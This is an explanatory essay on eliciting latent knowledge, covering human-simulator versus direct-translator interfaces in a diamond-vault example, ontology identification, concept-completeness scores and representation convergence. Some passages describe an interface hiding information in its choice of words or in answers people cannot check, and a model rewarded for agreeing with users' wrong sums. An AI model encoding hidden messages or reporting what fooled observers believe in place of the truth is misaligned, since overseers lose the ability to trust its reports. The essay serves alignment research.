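The random-seed reporter's answers vary exactly as much as the translator's, so a reward for variation favors neither. The random-seed reporter would also pass a check that replaces the activations with those of another clip, because a new seed can change the answer. If people are certain about the training clips, it fits the training labels perfectly, because there is then only one situation to pick. If human simulation is simpler and faster than translation, this version of it is too. A handful of clips with known answers would quickly expose it, because it finds only 5 percent of the thefts.

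A better proposal is to reward answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers are hard to use for this, especially if the second AI has limited computing power. But the interface could hide useful information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent would make this harder. The Alignment Research Center still sees a way around both restrictions, in which the interface chooses among situations that a person would find plausible and encodes the information in that choice. The footage doesn't settle whether anyone has tampered with the camera, so the interface could use its answer to that question as part of its code instead of reporting the truth.

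### What some conflict cases show about others

Training on conflict cases with true labels distinguishes a direct translator from a simulation of the people who were fooled. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool the observers and then labels the clips. The camera's software might have a hundred weaknesses. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing. On that clip, an interface that simulates this observer gets a higher loss than one that reports the tampering.

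But an interface could also simulate a better observer, one who checks all hundred weaknesses every time. Such an interface would match every label the operator can supply but still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. Christiano and colleagues consider giving the operator AI assistants, which would extend the range of attacks. But the assistants have to explain their discoveries to people, and training them to do that might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

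Training on conflict cases can therefore rule out only simulators of particular observers. Testing has a similar limit. If an interface makes no mistakes on 50 new conflict cases, a builder can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 6 percent. That bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way as those 50, so it doesn't cover a new kind of tampering.

To learn about new kinds of tampering, the builder can train on some methods, such as screens and recordings, and test on others, such as a replaced camera. Roger and colleagues did something similar with their Python vault, leaving a quarter of the more difficult types of action out of the training data. Their methods worked about as well on programs built from those actions, which is evidence that detection can extend beyond the exact tricks in the training set. But the same team wrote all the types of action, so the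 actions may share patterns that a stranger's attack would lack. In Kim and colleagues' work with transformed clips, training a system to recognise reversed videos taught it nothing about speed.

The Alignment Research Center describes the worst case, in which undetectable tampering has nothing in common with tampering that a person could detect. Even its early steps would not help in carrying out the detectable kind. A probe trained on failed attempts would then have no relevant examples, and its success on staged thefts would not show whether it could catch undetectable tampering.

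A recent idea is to label each training answer with how reliable it is. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, attach a description of the evaluator to every training example and, after training, ask for the answer that would satisfy a better evaluator than any in the data. In one experiment, a language model checked simple sums and earned rewards for agreeing with users even when they were wrong. When trained with descriptions of how easily each evaluator was swayed, then asked to satisfy one who couldn't be swayed, the model accepted an average of 21.6 percent of the wrong sums, compared with 47.9 percent when trained without descriptions. The 21.6 percent average covers nine training runs, three of which failed to learn the intended behaviour.

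In the vault example, the descriptions might be "a guard with one camera", "a guard with five cameras" and "an engineer who examined the pedestal". The interface is then asked for the answer of someone who knows everything. It could report what the predictor represents, or it could simulate a very well-informed engineer. Tests on the sums can't show which to expect, because anyone can check a sum.

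## When the model's knowledge has no ready description

Asking an interface for the answer that someone who knows everything would give assumes that words exist for that answer. Words do exist for the theft of the diamond, and the only difficulty is that the people who write the training labels can't see it, just as radiologists mostly can't see a patient's race in an X-ray. Better labels, from a simulator or hospital records, can solve that.

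Some of what a predictor represents has no word of its own. Suppose that a model trained on dashboard-camera video has a feature, one of the numbers in its latent state, that equals

0.5 · roughness + 0.3 · speed + 0.2 · darkness,

where each quantity runs from 0 to 1. Such a mixture might help to predict how blurred the next frame will be. A gravel track at walking pace at dusk (1, 0.2, 0.5) scores 0.66, and a fairly smooth road at full speed at night (0.2, 1, 1) scores 0.60. English has no word for this feature, but the formula describes it completely. If the three quantities vary independently and by the same amount, the word "rough" accounts for 0.25/0.38 of the feature's variance, or 66 percent. "Rough and fast" accounts for 89 percent.

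It is also possible that the predictor divides the world so differently that no description is clearly the right one. Imagine a feature that is either on or off, and 100 street clips of each of five kinds:

| Clip | Feature is on |
|---|---|
| Cyclist swerving round a parked car | 90 |
| Dog circling a lamp post | 80 |
| Leaves blowing round a corner | 60 |
| Shop shutter coming down | 70 |
| Cyclist riding straight ahead | 0 |

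Several descriptions fit about equally well:

| Description | Feature is on when the description fits | Description fits when the feature is on |
|---|---|---|
| A person or animal goes round an obstacle | 85% | 57% |
| Something goes round an obstacle | 77% | 77% |
| Anything but a cyclist riding straight ahead | 75% | 100% |

The leaves are mistakes if the feature stands for people and animals, but correct cases if it stands for anything that goes round an obstacle. More clips of the same kinds won't settle this, because they only show when the feature is on, not when it ought to be. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of how features vary together cannot solve it. The paper suggests looking at the tasks a representation serves. For example, if the predictor used this feature to forecast that something will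 soon disappear from view, that would favour a description that also covers the shutter.

### When the predictor's picture of the world differs from ours

Christiano and colleagues use the term ontology identification for the problem of matching a predictor's model of the world to a person's. They picture both models as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which.

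A predictor might represent the world as atoms where people see solid objects and liquids. Christiano and colleagues find this case useful for generating examples but think it unlikely. A predictor might also forecast events from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which people might not recognise the predictor's variables as abstractions at all. They compare this to the inside of a large language model, where researchers recognise only some of the structure. In 2021 they could not tell whether ontology identification made up 50 or 5 percent of the remaining problem.

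If the predictor models the world as atoms, its knowledge can still be described, but the description could be very long. To count the people in a room, a direct translator might have to work up from fields to atoms, molecules, solid objects and finally people. A human simulator needs only the predicted footage, however detailed the predictor's physics is.

Even so, Christiano and colleagues believe that a correct interface should exist for questions such as whether the diamond is in the room. This is plausible because answering a question doesn't require a name for every feature. If the dashboard-camera model has three features, each a different mixture of roughness, speed and darkness, an interface can usually work out the car's speed by solving three equations, even though none of the features has a name. However, this only helps with questions that someone thinks to ask.

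### Measuring what an interface leaves out

The aligner described earlier predicts CLIP's features from the predictor's. To estimate what CLIP lacks, a builder can run the regression in the opposite direction and predict the predictor's features zᵢ from CLIP's image vectors eᵢ:

minimise over V and c: (1/n) Σᵢ ‖Veᵢ + c − zᵢ‖².

The unexplained share of the variance, 1 − R², is a first estimate of what the text-aligned features leave out.

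In the toy version of the vault, CLIP has only the feature a, for how strongly the diamond looks present, and the predictor also has t, for tampering. Suppose the predictor sometimes has a third feature, n, for random camera grain, and that all three vary independently.

| Variance of the predictor's features | R², predictor to CLIP | R², CLIP to predictor |
|---|---|---|
| a: 1, t: 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
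| a: 1, t: 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| a: 1, t: 0.01, n: 3 | 1 | 0.25 |

The aligner fits perfectly in every row, although CLIP never represents tampering. The opposite regression shows this gap in the first row but barely shows it in the second, where tampering changes the latent state only slightly. In the third row, it leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained, but nearly all of that is grain. Unexplained variance therefore doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge, though even a small amount of it can include something as important as tampering.

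The number of dimensions also affects the result, as Moayeri and colleagues found when they mapped from CLIP to other models. If a predictor has 1,024 features that vary equally and independently, a linear map from 512 numbers can explain at most half of their variance, whatever the 512 numbers represent. CLIP may also contain some of the missing information in a form that a linear map can't recover. And captions may not capture all the variance that CLIP's image vectors explain.

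To make the estimate more useful, the builder could repeat the regression with a vision model that has as many dimensions as CLIP but was trained without text. Variance that this model explains and CLIP doesn't is unlikely to be random noise, though it could come from something trivial, such as the exact framing of the picture.

### How much of a decision the concepts account for

Another approach is to ask how well a set of concepts can reproduce the model's decisions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define a completeness score,

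η = (A_concepts − A_guess) / (A_model − A_guess),

where each A is an accuracy. To find A_concepts, they train a small network to turn the concept scores back into features of the model's intermediate layer, then pass the result through the rest of the model, which stays unchanged. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, guessing is right 10 percent of the time and the concepts alone give 74 percent, then η is 0.8.

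A list can score low even when it includes most of the concepts the model uses. Yeh and colleagues describe a model whose output is whether an odd number of concepts is present, where each is present with a probability of one half. The full list scores 1, but removing any one concept lowers the score to 0, because the others don't help to predict the answer at all.

A high score doesn't mean people can understand the concepts either. Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a complete set makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on something hard to explain. The score also compares accuracies, so the concepts could match the model's accuracy while making different mistakes.

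Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, connect completeness to unexplained variance. They reconstruct the latent state from the concepts, run the rest of the model on the reconstruction and compare the outputs. They show that

error in the output ≤ L · error in the reconstruction,

where both errors are root mean squares and L is the most that the output can change when the latent state moves by one unit. The best possible prediction of the output from the concepts is at least as accurate.

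The guarantee works in one direction only. If the output depends only on a, and a is the only concept, the third row of the vault table has a reconstruction error of 1.73 but an output error of zero. If the output is a + 10t instead, leaving out t in the second row loses only 1 percent of the variance in the latent state but half of the variance in the output. A builder who wants to know whether an omission matters should therefore measure its effect on the output. For V-JEPA 2, which doesn't classify anything, the output could be its prediction of the hidden blocks.

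### Finding directions first and naming them afterwards

Most of the interfaces so far start from words and look for them in the model. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, start from the model. They train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite CLIP's features e for a picture as

e ≈ Σ_c s_c p_c,

where most of the strengths s_c are zero and each p_c is a fixed direction. They then name each direction after the word whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to p_c, choosing from the 20,000 most frequent English words.

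People in a user study looked at the pictures that activated each direction most strongly and judged whether the pictures had something in common and whether the direction's name fitted them. The directions were more consistent than CLIP's individual neurons. But directions with no close match among the words were less consistent than the rest, and some seemed to have no meaning that people could recognise. Others were consistent but had the wrong name.

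A direction may get a wrong name only because of which words are on the list. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from the list, two bridge directions got the names "prague" and "lisbon". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge", the directions got those names.

They also tested whether the names predict what a classifier does. They trained a bird classifier on the named directions, using photos in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. On test photos without this pattern, it was 82.8 percent accurate. Keeping only the directions with bird-related names raised accuracy to 89.4 percent, and removing only those directions lowered it to 60.8 percent. This supports the names much better than a high cosine similarity does, at least for the broad distinction between birds and backgrounds.

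Many of CLIP's directions lie close to words, as expected of a model that learned from captions. For V-JEPA 2, a builder would first have to map each direction into CLIP's space with an aligner. Every mapped direction has a nearest word, even one that the aligner has almost erased. Suppose again that CLIP's one relevant feature is a + 0.05t. The aligner turns the predictor's tampering direction into a very short vector that points the same way as the diamond direction. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so the method would name the tampering feature "diamond". Checking the length of the mapped vector would help catch such cases.

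A better way to score a name is to collect new clips, label whether the name applies to each, and calculate the two percentages used for the street feature above. The clips should cover the feature's whole range of responses, not just the strongest. The dashboard-camera feature's strongest responses all come from rough roads at high speed in the dark, so a person who looked only at those might call it "racing down a gravel track at night". That name would leave out the feature's strong response to the same track at walking pace at dusk.

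Scoring names by image-text similarity is easier but less reliable. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses CLIP to score people's descriptions of vision models' features over 4,470 trials, then repeats the scoring with six other encoders. This guards against the quirks of a single encoder, but all seven were trained on images paired with text, so they may share omissions. Similarity can also favour a description of something that no picture shows, as when text-to-concept describes a photo of a bullfrog as "distinctive ribbit sound" in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*.

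*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to name the features of sparse autoencoders for text. One of its filters is a language model that rates how consistent a feature's examples are from 1 to 5 and is instructed to reject features that mix unrelated meanings. This is a sensible way to get clean examples, but good results on the remaining features provide little evidence about features that have no ready description.

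### Whether different models converge

Features without names would be less of a concern if all capable models ended up with much the same representation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data.

Huh and colleagues' main test uses pictures with captions. For each picture, they find the k most similar pictures according to a vision model and the k most similar captions according to a language model, then calculate what share of the two sets matches. Better language models tended to match vision models more closely. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

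They also give a theoretical argument. In an idealised world, every event produces one picture and one sentence, and neither loses any information. Certain contrastive models then learn similarities that equal, up to a constant,

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

which measures how much more often events a and b occur together than they would by chance. This number is the same whether the model learns from the pictures or the sentences. Real captions lose information, and Huh and colleagues accept that this limits how far the representations can agree.

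*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against full convergence. The original test used only 1,024 pictures, so a picture's nearest neighbours were often not very similar to it. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million pictures, comparing the k = 10 nearest neighbours, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When k was kept at 1 percent of the collection's size, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the examples within them differently. A smaller test with a video encoder showed the same pattern.

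Short captions only partly explain the limited agreement between vision and language models. Longer captions increased it, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models. The finer structure that vision and language models don't share is consistent across models of the same kind, so it isn't noise.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of similarity rise with a model's size even when two representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions to measure the scores that arise by chance. After this correction, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1 percent of the collection,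 so the remaining agreement is also coarse.

*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares 58 models and concludes that they converge towards language in particular, though it presents its explanation as an interpretation, not a proof. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but finds no good reason to attribute this to a shared model of an underlying reality.

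### What convergence would mean for translation

This debate matters to anyone building an interface because most of the recent methods for aligning representations or extracting concepts implicitly assume that training recovers a shared hidden source, according to *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026). If Huh and colleagues are right, a simple map should be enough to translate a capable predictor that has never used language, and captioned examples would mainly speed up the process. The regression from CLIP's features would leave little unexplained except noise. But Huh and colleagues expect convergence only from models that are good at many tasks, so a predictor trained to run a single vault might never converge.

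If models share only broad categories, an interface can be reliable about whether a clip shows a car but unreliable about finer distinctions. The vault's owner would most need help with those finer distinctions, because a real diamond and a convincing fake belong to the same broad category. If models converge towards language, translation would become easier partly because predictors would lose distinctions that language doesn't make.

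Two models can disagree about neighbours even when one representation can be translated exactly into the other. In an example from Koepke and colleagues, the vision model matches a car to another car in the same pose, while the language model matches it to a caption about the same make. Suppose that both models represent pose p and make m, but the vision model stores (3p, m) and the language model stores (p, 3m). A car that differs by one unit in make is then at a distance of 1 for the vision model and 3 for the language model, and these distances are swapped for a car that differs by one unit in pose. The models therefore choose different neighbours, but dividing the vision model's first number by 3 and multiplying its second by 3 gives the language model's representation exactly. Translation fails only if the language model doesn't represent pose at all. The neighbour score can't distinguish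 these two cases, so a builder has to fit the map and test it on new examples.

Even full convergence would not determine whether the interface is a direct translator or a human simulator, because a simple map into words could start from the model's representation of either the diamond or the footage.
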